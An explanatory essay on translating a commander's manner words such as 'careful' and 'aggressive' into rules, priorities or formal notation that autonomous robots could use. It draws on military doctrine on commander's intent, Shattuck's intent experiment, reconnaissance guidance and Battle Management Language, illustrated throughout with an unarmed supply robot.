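# Encoding a commander's values, such as "aggressive" or "careful", as guidance for autonomous robots

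## What a commander's intent says, and where words like "careful" fit

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Commanders issue it with the order, and subordinates use it to adapt when the plan no longer fits. Commanders often also say how they want the work done, such as aggressively, carefully or with little force. Soldiers who have trained in the same army usually have a fair idea of what such a word means in practice. An autonomous robot, here a machine that chooses its own route and actions without continuous remote control, cannot act on the word until somebody translates it into a rule, a number or a passage of text that its software can use. Military scientists, roboticists and engineers of driverless cars have attempted such translations. Others have preferred to leave the judgement to people.

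### Intent and mission command

The content of an intent statement is more or less settled. Under the US Army's 2012 planning doctrine, quoted in Holder's *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (2017), it should give the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* notes that a 1993 Army manual also required subordinates two echelons down to understand the intent. A company commander who loses contact with the battalion can then still work out what the commander above the battalion wanted.

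A statement of commander's intent belongs to mission command, a style in which the commander states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. Steward (2022), in *Mission Command*, calls the ability to task people with minimal explicit instruction a key component of this style, because subordinates can then exploit an opening without waiting for new orders. In the opening chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), Colonel Bernd Horn, a Canadian officer, writes that the commander gives subordinates the effect they are to achieve, the reason for it and the resources, and then imposes as few control measures as possible. He adds that inexperienced subordinates may not manage with so little direction, and that some crises need a quick, direct order.

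Horn's example comes from Rwanda. In August 1994 the Canadian commander of the UN mission there received reports of mass killings in the south-east of the country. He was short of troops, so he sent a single platoon to provide a presence, raise the population's confidence and find out whether the reports were true. The directive, as Horn gives it, contained nothing about method, and the platoon worked that out itself. Its soldiers, fewer than 40 of them, patrolled so constantly, on foot and in vehicles, that local officials believed at least one company had arrived, and perhaps two.

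The US Army calls this kind of freedom disciplined initiative. The subordinate may depart from the plan, and checks each departure by asking whether it still supports what the commander wanted overall. Many commanders struggle to write a statement of intent that subordinates can use this way, according to *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent* (Leakey, 2015).

### Goal, constraint and manner

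A commander might tell an unarmed supply robot, a small tracked vehicle carrying water and medicine, "Take this to the village, stay off the bridge, and be careful."

The goal is to get the supplies to the village, and anyone can check at the end of the run whether they arrived. Staying off the bridge is a constraint, which the robot may not break whatever it would gain. The planning software removes every route that uses the bridge, even one that would halve the journey, and chooses from the rest. "Careful" is a manner word, which describes how to do the task without naming a result or ruling out a route.

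Suppose two routes remain. The valley road takes forty minutes and runs through a crowded market. The hill track takes seventy minutes and is empty of people, but its surface is loose and the robot might tip over and lose the load. Both routes lead to the village and avoid the bridge, so the goal and the constraint can't settle the choice. To choose, the software needs guidance that ranks or limits the ways of doing a task by what the commander holds important, without prescribing one specific action. Such guidance may be called a normative guideline.

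People who draft orders switch between these forms, often for good reasons, but each rewording keeps only part of the original meaning. "Be careful" can become the constraint "keep below 10 km/h", which is easy to check but also forbids 11 km/h on an empty road. It can also become part of the goal, as in "deliver the medicine unbroken", which doesn't protect the people in the market.

Lists of what an intent statement should contain tend to leave out the manner in which a mission should be carried out. Rolls's *Commander's Intent Redux* summarises the work of the psychologist Gary Klein, who identified seven kinds of information that help subordinates understand an intent: the purpose, the objective, the steps, the reasons for the plan, the decisions likely to come up, the outcomes to avoid, and the constraints. Of these, "outcomes to avoid" comes closest to "careful". Gustavsson's notation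 for intent later included a separate category for the commander's style, called "expressives".

### What a commander leaves unsaid

A human driver given the same order would probably not ask what "careful" meant. Two Canadian defence scientists, Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, offer an explanation that distinguishes explicit from implicit intent, which Bryant, Blais and Baranski describe in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's collection. Explicit intent is what the commander communicates publicly, in written or spoken orders and in the questions and answers that follow. Implicit intent is the internalised expectations, beliefs and values that guide how people understand an order.

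Pigeau and McCann draw explicit and implicit intent as a pyramid. Explicit intent is the small tip. Beneath it are a personal layer, from an individual's own experience; a military layer, from doctrine and tradition; and a cultural layer, which includes social norms and moral values. They believe each layer has more influence than the one above it. Bryant and his co-authors accept the distinction between explicit and implicit intent but are cautious about the pyramid. They know of no prior evidence that influence increases so regularly from layer to layer, and they point out that a given belief can be hard to assign to one layer.

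Farrell (2004) gives a small example in which the explicit intent is "to capture the hill". The unstated part might be "with minimal battle damage" or "with Air Force assets only". Using only Air Force assets is a constraint that an operation either meets or doesn't. Minimizing damage is a matter of manner and comes in degrees, so an officer has to judge how much damage counts as minimal when less damage means a slower advance. Farrell thought that asking people in different staff positions how they interpret the commander's intent could draw out such expectations.

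For the supply robot, the word "careful" is explicit, but nearly everything it conveys is implicit. A driver from the unit might know that the commander lost a vehicle on the hill track last winter (the personal layer), that the unit slows to walking pace near crowds (military), and that people come before cargo (cultural). People acquire this knowledge over years of training and shared service. Holder cites an argument from an earlier review by Bryant and others that people who share less implicit intent need more explicit intent to reach the same understanding. The supply robot starts with no implicit intent, so explicit intent would have to convey the whole meaning.

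### The quarrel over manner in doctrine

Armies disagree about whether manner belongs in the written statement. In *Commander's Intent Defined*, Ettore reported a definition that the Marine Corps University had approved. Under that definition, the statement must give the end state and may add the purpose, the enemy's intentions and the enemy's critical weakness. He called phrases such as "we will attack vigorously" and "try not to get bogged down" useless and said they don't belong in the statement. He wanted statements to be short because short ones are easier to send by radio and to remember under extreme stress.

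In February 2025 Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, made the same complaint, writing that many intent statements in his army merely restate the mission or are "collections of adjectives that lack significance". He would abolish the separate intent paragraph and put a clear purpose in the mission statement instead. He notes that Canadian staff manuals of 1939, 1949 and 1991 had no such paragraph and that commanders managed without it. Bryant and his co-authors report a related concern that any statement of method could detract from the goals and inhibit initiative.

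Other doctrine includes at least one part of manner in the intent, the willingness to take risks. In the 2010 edition of Joint Publication 3-0, the US manual for joint operations, the intent includes where the commander will accept risk. Canada's *Command in Land Operations* (2007), which Rolls quotes and criticises, requires a statement on acceptable risk, and Horn's definition also mentions acceptable risk. Rolls doubts that such statements belong in tactical orders, where speed matters, and would leave them out, move them to an annex or let commanders discuss them with their staffs. British doctrine goes further and recommends that commanders add their "personality and approach". A writer on Wavell Room, a British site for military debate, complained in 2021 that the British Army's format had no place for this.

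The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) falls between these positions. It recommends stating the purpose, method and end state, in that order. It emphasises purpose, because the purpose endures while tasks change, and allows the commander to add how he expects to succeed. It also advises commanders to explain their terms with a phrase such as "by defeat I mean", which would help with manner words. When commanders add freely, the line between the intent and the plan can become unclear. Dotterer describes this happening at a US Army training centre, where company commanders issued lengthy guidance under the heading of intent.

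The two camps seem to have different sentences in mind. "Vigorously" gives a marine no information, because no commander orders a half-hearted attack. A statement of acceptable risk, such as "I would rather the medicine came tomorrow than lose it tonight", is informative because another commander might have chosen differently. "Be careful" falls between these two. It excludes something, since a commander might instead tell the supply robot to hurry and ignore scratches, but it doesn't specify what the robot should protect or how much delay to accept in protecting it.

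Experimental evidence on this point is limited. Winner and colleagues (2007), whose study Holder describes, compared intent statements that prescribed particular courses of action with statements that set priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing among them. Explicit priorities led to better shared interpretation and better adaptation. This result supports writing values down as priorities, but it offers little support for bare adjectives, which the study, as Holder describes it, did not test.

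Ettore's objection also depends on who receives the order. "Vigorously" is redundant for a marine because training has already made vigour implicit in the order. For a machine without that training, the word may be the only thing in the order that expresses this expectation, in which case somebody has to specify what it means.

### Why "careful" resists specification

Being careful comes in degrees, unlike being on the bridge. A run can be slightly careful, very careful or too careful. How much care a run needs to count as careful depends on the comparison class, the set of things against which the speaker is measuring it. Fifteen kilometres an hour is careful for a truck on an open road but reckless for a robot between market stalls. In symbols, a run *r* counts as careful relative to a class *C* when *c(r)* > *s(C)*, where *c* measures the care in the run and *s(C)* is the standard that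 the class sets. The commander's two words specify neither the measure nor the class, so they don't determine the standard.

Care is also hard to measure because it has several dimensions. Suppose the valley road takes the robot close past 200 people, with a 1 in 500 chance of tipping over, while the hill track takes it past nobody, with a 1 in 20 chance. The road is safer for the medicine, but the track is safer for people. Better sensors would make these figures more accurate but wouldn't settle the choice, because someone must still decide how much each consideration matters relative to the other. Wear on the vehicle, damage to farmland and late arrival would each add another dimension.

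Calling a robot's run "careful" describes it and usually also praises it. Someone who thought the same run had wasted half an hour would call it timid. "Aggressive" can be a compliment in an infantry report and a criticism in a report on a driver. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), call such terms "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. A log of speeds and distances can show what the robot did, but whether it was careful depends partly on whether that much caution was right in the circumstances.

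Philosophers dispute whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term like "careful" can be separated. If they can, an engineer can code the descriptive part (low speed, wide berth, gentle braking) and leave the approving or disapproving to people. If they cannot, there may be no descriptive pattern that all careful conduct shares, and a list that fits past cases can fail on a new one even if it is coded correctly.

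Whether "careful" means slower or faster depends on the circumstances. In the market, the robot should go slower because people step out between stalls, and at walking pace it can stop in time. On a stretch of the hill track beneath a slope that sheds rocks, it should go faster if the surface will bear it, because the danger grows with every minute it spends there. The commander's word and concern for the load are the same in both places. A quantity such as speed can serve as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a value, but only within the circumstances for which somebody chose it.

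### Holder's scale of robot behaviour

In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Holder tried to explain what soldiers could mean by "intent" when they spoke to a robot. He reviewed the research on human command, asked his engineering colleagues how they used the term in their work, and sorted robot behaviour into seven types. The types are ordered roughly by how much interpretation and background knowledge they require, from little to a great deal.

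| Type | What the robot has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic commands | Carry out an instruction, choosing only details such as the exact path | Go to a waypoint and watch |
| 2. Ambiguous references | Work out which object or place the speaker means | Go behind the parked car |
| 3. Performance conditions | Interpret an abstract condition on how to act | Go there undetected |
| 4. Determine tasking | Turn a broad assignment into particular objects and actions | Search the buildings in an area for threats |
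| 5. Adaptation from goal or assignment | Recognise that the situation has changed, and change the task | Break off to recover a casualty |
| 6. Multihuman context | Take input from several people and report back to them | Decide which of two conflicting requests comes first |
| 7. No consistent human input | Choose its own tasks in support of a mission | Stay on duty with only an end state to work towards |

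Manner words first appear at type 3. Holder's example is "Go there covertly/undetected". In the simplest approach he describes, the robot follows rules such as staying close to buildings and out of open areas. In the most demanding, it reasons about who could see it, from where, and what blocks the line of sight. Either way, the robot must already have knowledge that connects the condition to possible behaviour. Holder also names urgency and self-preservation as conditions of this kind. Much of the knowledge required concerns terrain: vegetation, roads, buildings, obstacles and weather.

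Holder did not count type 3 as a real test of intent. He wrote that through type 3, people still tell the robot exactly what to do and leave it some flexibility about how, and that a real test needs the ambiguity that begins at type 4. "Careful" fits the definition of type 3 but is a harder case than his example, because deciding whether a robot was careful takes some judgement, whereas whether anybody saw it is a question of fact. If a landslide closes the hill track and the market is too crowded to enter, the careful course may be to turn back, and a robot that decides to do so is working at type 5. Holder warned that an early type on his list could prove more complex in practice than a later one.

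He wanted robots to have disciplined initiative, the same freedom that commanders give to people. *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) offers an older argument against this. It assumes that only humans command, since command requires creativity, will and a readiness to accept responsibility. An automated system with authority to act cannot accept responsibility, so its human commander must answer for actions over which he or she now has less authority. On this account, a coded meaning for "careful" would belong to control, which people devise beforehand to manage risk, rather than to command. Holder nearly agrees in an appendix, where he writes that a robot has no real commitment and follows a tasking as best it can reason to do so. If the supply robot spills the medicine, the commander answers for the loss, even though an engineer whom the commander has never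 met may have decided what "careful" meant.

The appendix reprints replies from Holder's colleagues, which indicate how the laboratory approached such decisions. One engineer proposed taking a fixed task, going to a waypoint, and adding an adjustable speed setting to represent urgency. He asked the team to assume that the robots would not learn and that programmers would hard-code their default behaviour. Another colleague wondered whether a robot that speeds up on hearing "urgent" is inferring anything or just running that code. Holder noticed that most replies treated intent as a way to settle spatial references and parameters such as speed and priority, and that only one mentioned purpose or goals. He recalled a robot from another project that was assigned to watch a back door. When the enemy ran past it along the side of the house, the robot had no way to recognise that this mattered.

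Holder proposed using rules to handle the implicit part of intent. In 2017 he did not expect that robots would, in the near term, need or be able to use much of the implicit knowledge that people draw on. Programmers would have to code whatever knowledge the robots did need as rules, along with ways to match each rule to the missions and contexts where it applies. This would also have to take little effort, since a robot that needs too much preparation saves its operators no work. He thought it feasible that some future robot would receive orders as electronic documents and extract what it needed. His estimate of what robots could do was based on the machines of 2017, so it is not a guide to what present ones can do.

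The proposal to write values as rules does not depend on that estimate, and his two sample rules illustrate the work involved. "Minimize harm to humans" is a matter of degree, so it needs a measure of harm and a decision about how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk. "Always give priority to casualty assistance" is stricter. Unless the rule included an exception, the supply robot would interrupt a delivery of medicine to a village to help someone with a sprained ankle.

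## How human subordinates interpret a commander's intent

A commander deciding whether to trust a robot with an order to be "careful" needs to know how often people misinterpret such orders. A few experiments have tested this, but with whole statements of intent rather than single words like "careful". In the best-known experiment, officers did worse than the doctrine of mission command might suggest.

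### Shattuck's field experiment

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, ran that experiment in the 1990s. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) treats command as a case of supervision at a distance, like air traffic control.

Four active-duty battalions took part. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They knew only that the exercise would give the battalion practice in preparing orders.

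An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their specific mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted overall. In the other, they had finished their mission with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. The battalion's intent statement contained enough information to guide a response to either report. Each battalion commander described what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders gave their own answers, and he judged whether each one matched his intent.

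Sixteen company commanders each received two reports, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 answers as matches, or 53%, but six of those were poor matches. In three, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but he accepted it because he liked the direction of the subordinate's thinking. Excluding those six leaves 11 of 32, or about 34%. Holder prints the two rates as 52% and 32%, which appear to be slips, since 17/32 is 53.1% and 11/32 is 34.4%.

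The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the length of time made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that implicit intent builds up through service together, but a sample of 16 officers is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Some pairs of officers also disagreed about doctrinal terms, including "delay". In US doctrine, a delay is an operation in which a force under pressure gives up ground to gain time. A subordinate who understands the word more loosely might hold a position that the commander expected him to give up in stages. The officers in these pairs disagreed even though they belonged to the same army, whose manuals define "delay" but not "careful".

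### What the match rate measures

Misunderstood intent explains only some of the failures. One company commander proposed repositioning his unit when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit its flank during the move. He could have made that mistake even if he knew exactly what his superior wanted. Others refused to act without more information, overlooked reports they already had about the enemy, or kept to their assigned mission while events nearby endangered the larger purpose. The unsuccessful officers generally did not refer to the battalion commander's intent. The successful officers referred to it, began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting.

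In the scoring, each battalion commander compared the answers with his own prediction, so a sound idea that hadn't occurred to him could count as a failure. The sample is also small. Treating all 32 episodes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 52% around the stricter rate, but each officer contributed two episodes and each battalion eight, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

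The two rates would set different standards for a robot. Suppose the commander expects the supply robot to take the hill track to avoid the crowded market, and the robot takes it only because the valley road is missing from its map. This counts as a match under the lenient standard because the commander would accept the result, but not under the strict one, because the robot chose the route for a different reason. The lenient standard may be enough for a commander who cares only about today's delivery, but it is a poor way to predict what the robot will do tomorrow with a better map.

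### Stating values instead of actions

The intent statements that subordinates receive vary widely. Holder reports that Klein collected 97 of them and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. They often departed from doctrine in both content and structure. With so much variation, a subordinate can't tell whether a commander who didn't mention risk was indifferent to it or was being brief.

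A long statement can also hide the commander's priority. Shattuck describes a brigade commander at the National Training Center who was proud of his intent statements. One of them mostly described method, with a task for each unit. At a briefing later in the exercise, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. The brigade commander replied, somewhat frustrated, that the battalion had one thing to get right, because otherwise another task force couldn't get through. Shattuck thought this answer was arguably clearer than the written intent statement.

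Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, set their comparison of prescribed actions with stated priorities in a simulated law-enforcement task. To measure shared interpretation, the experimenters had people rank possible courses of action and calculated the rank correlation between the commander's order and the subordinate's. A rank correlation is 1 when two people put the options in the same order and −1 when one order reverses the other. The usual version, Spearman's, is

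*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of options and *d* is the difference between the two ranks that an option receives.

Suppose the commander of the supply robot prefers, in order, to wait until the market closes, to use the hill track, to take the valley road at walking pace, and to turn back. One driver agrees on the first two and swaps the last two. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so *ρ* is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Another driver puts the valley road first, which means driving through the crowd, and waiting third, but agrees about the rest. The sum is then 8, and *ρ* is 0.2.

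With this measure, nobody has to judge whether an answer is close enough, whereas Shattuck's battalion commanders had to. But ranking a list is easier than thinking of a response unaided. The coefficient also gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, although a subordinate normally carries out only the first choice.

Stated priorities had an advantage when missions changed unexpectedly, and the supply run suggests why. If a landslide closes the hill track, an order to use it no longer helps, but "protect bystanders first, then the load, then the schedule" still ranks the remaining options. The ranking does not settle whether a tiny risk to bystanders outweighs the near-certain loss of the medicine; numerical weights are meant to settle this. The evidence comes from a single experiment in a simulated police setting, so the direction of the result is more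 reliable than any estimate of its size.

The wording of the intent may also matter. In *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, Hayne, Troup and Li gave teams in a game two different statements of intent and found a significant difference in how the teams worked together. It is less clear how far such findings apply to other armies and tasks. Holder summarises a 2002 analysis by Murphy for Australia's defence science organisation, in which US and Australian soldiers prioritised different components of intent. Soldiers at different levels of command also differed on how important it was to hear the intent in person. Understanding varied between scenarios, and even between teams facing the same scenario.

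### How reconnaissance guidance breaks up "aggressive"

Scouts depend heavily on knowing how a commander wants a task done. A scout who hurries and doesn't mind being seen may cover a lot of ground but give away the commander's plans. One who stays hidden may report too late to be of use. An order to "scout aggressively" doesn't specify how to balance speed against concealment.

The US Army's *Reconnaissance and Security Operations* (2015) requires more specific guidance, in four parts. The Company Leader's *What Is Commander's Reconnaissance Guidance?* (2019), written for junior US Army officers, lists them as focus, tempo, criteria for engaging and disengaging, and criteria for displacement. An unarmed robot could use a version of the same list, for example if the commander sends the supply robot out empty the day before the delivery to look at both routes.

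| Part of the guidance | What the commander decides | Possible guidance for the supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | What to find out | Whether the hill track will bear the load, and when the market is crowded |
| Tempo | How much detail to collect in the time available, and how far to avoid being seen | Check every stretch of the track, in plain view |
| Engagement and disengagement | When to make contact and when to break it | Stop if a person comes within three metres, and back away if the person is still there after a minute |
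| Displacement | When to leave the position or area | Return when the battery falls to 40% |

The tempo of reconnaissance combines two choices. Reconnaissance is rapid when scouts look for a few key facts in a short time, and deliberate when they work slowly and in detail. It is forceful when they need not worry much about being observed, and stealthy when they must avoid detection. A commander can combine these in any way, for example by asking for a rapid and stealthy look at a single road, though everyday talk of "aggressive" scouting tends to merge speed with visibility.

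According to The Company Leader's *Understanding the Tempo of Reconnaissance* (2019), commanders who have set the tempo must still state whether the engagement criteria are aggressive or discreet. "Aggressive" then applies only to contact with the enemy, which is an improvement because a scout won't take it as an instruction to drive faster. But the scout still needs to know which kinds of contact to seek and which to avoid, so the commander has to specify those conditions.

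The commander and the scout can agree beforehand on written conditions for withdrawal and check afterwards whether they were met. An engineer could code the robot's three-metre limit and battery threshold in an afternoon.

Subordinates need judgement when the parts of an intent conflict or a condition fits the situation badly. Suppose the robot has checked all but the last and steepest stretch of the track when its battery reaches 40%. Under the displacement criterion it should return, but the mission's focus was to learn whether the track would bear the load, and that may well depend on the steepest stretch. A human scout might go another hundred metres and explain later. In the market, where somebody is always within three metres, the engagement criterion would stop the robot almost at once, but the commander presumably had an empty road in mind when setting it.

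The Army warns in the manual's introduction that the text is no substitute for common sense, professional judgement and "leaders' imperatives to act aggressively". The manual does not define "aggressively", although it requires commanders to be more specific.

The four parts remain in use, but they evidently don't ensure that commanders give clear guidance. *Reconnaissance and Security After ARSTRUC* (Carrier, Christy and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the US Army's training centre in Hohenfels, Germany, calls them the minimum that a commander must articulate. It reports that observers at all the Army's combat training centres consistently see commanders struggle to give clear guidance. Brigades had this problem even when they arrived with a cavalry squadron, a specialist scouting unit trained for the task. ARSTRUC, a reorganisation, has since removed the squadrons from many brigades, which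 now also lack some of that expertise.

The same article reports that brigades planned to use drones as sensors that could work around the clock in any weather, but cold weather cut battery performance and operators needed rest. A drone also cannot search for the enemy, develop targets and assess results at the same time. Carrier and colleagues want drone operators to know which requirement matters most at any moment. They add that this requires adhering to the commander's intent, as set out in the reconnaissance guidance, rather than strictly obeying the plan.

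### Back-briefs, rehearsals and "what if"

Commanders can also find misunderstandings before an operation begins. In a back-brief, subordinates restate the order and explain how they plan to carry it out, so that the commander can correct mistakes. The plan reveals more than the restatement, because a driver can repeat "be careful" without knowing what the commander meant by it. If he says that he will take the valley road at walking pace, the commander learns that he thinks "careful" means "slow", and can explain that it meant avoiding the market.

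In a rehearsal, the subordinates walk or talk through the operation together. This can also reveal conflicts between their plans that individual back-briefs might miss. For example, the driver may intend to wait for the market to close, while the clinic's staff expect to collect the medicine at noon.

Carrier and colleagues recommend starting this conversation earlier. The brigade commander and the scouting unit's commander meet to work out the reconnaissance guidance while the brigade is still analysing its mission. The brigade then publishes the guidance in the second warning order, an early notice that lets battalions plan before the full order is ready. A scout commander who finds a phrase unclear can say so while there is still time to change it.

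Shattuck's experiment suggests that an ordinary back-brief doesn't show a commander what subordinates will do if circumstances change. His company commanders had already briefed their orders to their battalion commanders, yet on the strict count they matched the intent only a third of the time. This is probably because they had briefed their original plans, whereas in the experiment they had to say what they would do once those plans no longer fitted.

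Shattuck therefore proposed that units rehearse departures from the plan. The unit's second-in-command, the executive officer, writes three to five situation reports in which the mission has become impossible or unexpectedly easy but the intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do, and the subordinates separately record their own reasoning. The commander and subordinates then watch the recordings together while the executive officer looks for why their reasoning differed, such as an unfamiliar doctrinal term or a low tolerance for uncertainty. Shattuck predicted large improvements. The four battalion commanders in his study found the exercise worthwhile, but he did not report whether their subordinates' decisions matched theirs more often afterwards.

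Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, measured understanding before and after a simpler exercise. The leader describes a scenario, changes it with "what if" questions, and asks the subordinates for their answers and reasoning. The method fits on a folding pocket card. While interviewing officers for the design, the researchers noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without exploring why an answer did or did not fit their intent, so they included an instruction on the card to deal with one question at a time.

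One sample scenario starts from the motto "Mission first. People always." A soldier is doing his job well although his marriage is in trouble. A comrade back from leave has seen the soldier's wife flirting with several men in a bar, and asks the leader whether to tell him. Taken literally, the motto supports saying nothing, because the soldier is performing well, but also supports telling him, because people always matter. A follow-up question about whether the soldier is about to go on leave himself prompts the leader to explain which consideration should prevail, and when.

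The researchers tried the method with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, whose leaders discussed one tactical and one social scenario with them for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, the subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leader's significantly better than before, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from spending an hour together or from answering similar questions twice. Agreement on a questionnaire may also not last when a real plan fails, and the researchers had assembled some of the teams and chosen their leaders at random.

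A US Army handbook of table-top exercises for scouts advises commanders to stress that the tactical problems have no correct answer, since the purpose is to let the commander see how the scouts think. A commander could likewise see what a robot's engineers had taken "careful" to mean if he or she could run situations such as a flooded road, a crowded market or a half-empty battery through the planning software the evening before a mission.

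### A fair comparison between people and machines

There is some evidence that people handle manner words well when they can discuss them, but much less that they do so when they first read an order. Shattuck's officers had years of common training and a written intent that contained enough information, yet their commanders accepted barely half of their answers. None of these experiments measured how people interpret "careful" or "aggressive" on its own. They might do better with these words because everyone knows their everyday sense, or worse because no manual defines them.

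It would be fairly easy to test directly whether drivers and a robot interpret "carefully" as their commander does. The commander could order a dozen drivers from one unit to take medicine to a village carefully, and each driver would rank the possible routes. The experimenters would then close one route, a hill track, and ask for new rankings. They could give the robot's software the same two problems and score all the answers against rankings the commander had recorded beforehand. If they also asked the commander which first choices were acceptable, they would have to hide which ones came from the software.

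The test should also allow for questions. A driver can ask, "Careful with the people or with the medicine?" and get a short answer from the commander, but a robot with no way to ask has to act on whatever meaning its engineers coded. The pattern of mistakes matters as well as the average score, because twelve robots running the same software will all repeat the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions. Twelve drivers who misunderstand "careful" will probably do so in several ways, and some may notice the disagreement when they talk to one another.

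## A formal notation for a commander's style

Commanders usually write their orders as prose. In the early 2000s, researchers working for the US Army began to design Battle Management Language (BML), a formal language for writing orders as data. Michael Hieb, one of BML's designers, and Per Gustavsson, a researcher at the Swedish defence company Saab, later extended the language so that an intent statement could include the commander's style.

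### Orders as data

The commander's intent and orders are the most critical information in a command system, but they travelled through it as free text, which a computer could store and forward but not act on. *Extensible Battle Management Language (XBML)* (Hieb, Tolk and colleagues, 2004) described this as the problem that BML should solve. The free text took its vocabulary from manuals and task lists with overlapping definitions, and no clear rules governed how to combine the terms. People manage with such language because they can ask questions and draw on shared training, although some of the officers in Shattuck's experiment still disagreed about what "delay" meant.

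Training made the problem more pressing. Commanders wanted to practise on the equipment they would use in the field, so they needed to send orders from it to simulated units. Without a common format, somebody had to read each order and re-enter it for the simulation. Hieb and colleagues defined BML as an unambiguous language for commanding forces and equipment and for giving everyone the same picture of the situation. They intended it for real troops, simulated troops and "future robotic forces". By early 2003 the developers had demonstrated a prototype with an actual brigade order from the US Army's National Training Center.

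A BML order specifies who, what, where, when and why. For example, the supply robot (who) might have to deliver the medicine (what) to the village clinic (where) before noon (when) so that the clinic can treat its patients (why). If each part uses terms with fixed meanings, a program can check whether the clinic is on the map and whether noon has passed. But the order has no place for "how", so an operator whose commander adds "carefully" has to leave the word out, attach it as a note that the software will ignore, or turn it into a task or a limit.

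Even the five answers need more detail than people usually give. In *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) pointed out that "where" could mean a unit's current location or the place where it should act. Under "what", a unit that can plan for itself needs only the name of the task, as in mission command, but a machine that cannot plan may need every step. Machines also need prohibitions, such as not crossing a certain line on the map, written as explicit tasks, because a program checks only what its instructions contain. A human driver who has been told to stay off the bridge keeps that in mind while doing everything else.

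In a 2009 NATO experiment, the Norwegian Army's Land Warfare Centre wrote a battalion order in the ordinary way, as text and graphics. The experiment team had to elaborate and clarify it before they could put it into BML and run it on French and British simulators. A human battalion staff would presumably have filled most of the gaps in the order without noticing them.

### A place for style in the grammar

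Intent was harder to formalise than tasks. Hieb and Schade (2007) observed that there was no well-established method of modelling it. They wanted orders to be unambiguous enough for automatic processing but expressive enough to convey the commander's goals. The two researchers also developed a grammar for BML, made up of production rules. A production rule states what an expression of a given kind may consist of. Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, presented the rule for command intent, which follows the US Army's planning manual:

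Command intent → (Expanded purpose) (Key tasks) [End state]

He illustrated it with Skavsta, a Swedish airport. The commander wanted the airport to be operational, usable by friendly aircraft, and safe from direct fire, surface-to-air missiles and mortars. In the notation, this became three statements that should hold at a set time: the airport is operational, the aircraft there are operational, and there is no report of mortar fire at the airport.

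This translation changes the meaning, even apart from style. The three statements omit direct fire and missiles, perhaps to keep the example short. "Mortars cannot affect the airport" is also a stronger condition than "there is no report of mortar fire". If a mortar crew were within range but had not yet fired, there would be no report of mortar fire, but mortars could still affect the airport.

To include style, Gustavsson added an element called "expressives" to the rule for intent, and a further rule for what an expressive contains:

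Command intent → (Expanded purpose) (Key tasks) [End state] (Expressives)*

Expressives → Style Value

In such grammars, round brackets usually mark an optional element and an asterisk allows any number of them, including none. The style is an aspect of how the commander works, and the value is its setting, as in "use of power and force: low". Gustavsson listed eight styles: experience, risk taking, use of power and force, diplomacy, ethics, norms, creativity and unorthodox behaviour.

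This rule lets a commander change "low" to "high" without rewriting the tasks, and a program can find the setting without searching through a paragraph. The rule is less helpful when the commander leaves the setting out, because a missing setting is as hard to interpret as a prose statement that doesn't mention risk.

The eight styles also differ in kind. "Use of power and force: low" can guide a choice between two plans, but "Experience: low" only describes the commander. Ettore's complaint about "vigorously" applies to "Ethics: high", since no commander would order the opposite. The mixture makes more sense given the two uses Gustavsson foresaw. Commanders could state their style to others, or a staff could build models of commanders for planning and war games. In such a model, a commander's experience may help predict what he or she will do.

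The notation would record both the description "this commander takes risks" and the instruction "take risks" as "risk taking: high". A robot that treated the description as an instruction might drive recklessly for a commander who is bold with his own career but cautious with medicine.

"Careful" and "aggressive" are not on the list of styles, so somebody has to translate them into styles that are. "Aggressive" could become high risk taking, high use of force, or both. "Careful" most naturally becomes "risk taking: low", but the rule has no place to record who or what bears the risk, and the supply robot's choice of route depends on that.

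### The low-force example

Gustavsson showed how an expressive might affect a decision by continuing the airport example. The commander wants to suppress the mortar fire. Each option is an effect, for which the grammar has another rule:

Effect → Why Verb Affected Executer Likelihood Label

"Why" is the result wanted, here the suppression of the mortar fire. The verb is the action, "affected" is its object (an enemy company in every case), and the executer is the unit that would act. The likelihood is the chance that this action by this unit will produce the result. Gustavsson considered three verbs and two units, a company of mechanised infantry and a pair of Gripen fighter aircraft, and gave these likelihoods:

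| Verb | Mechanised infantry company | Two Gripen aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

A program that looks for the highest likelihood of success selects Destroy with the aircraft, at 90%. But this commander's style is to use little violence, which is written in the order as "use of power and force: low". Gustavsson notes that doctrine defines Disrupt and Divert as less violent than Destroy. If the program removes both Destroy options, the best of the remaining four is Disrupt with the infantry company, at 60%. Following the commander's preference thus raises the chance of failure from 10% to 40%.

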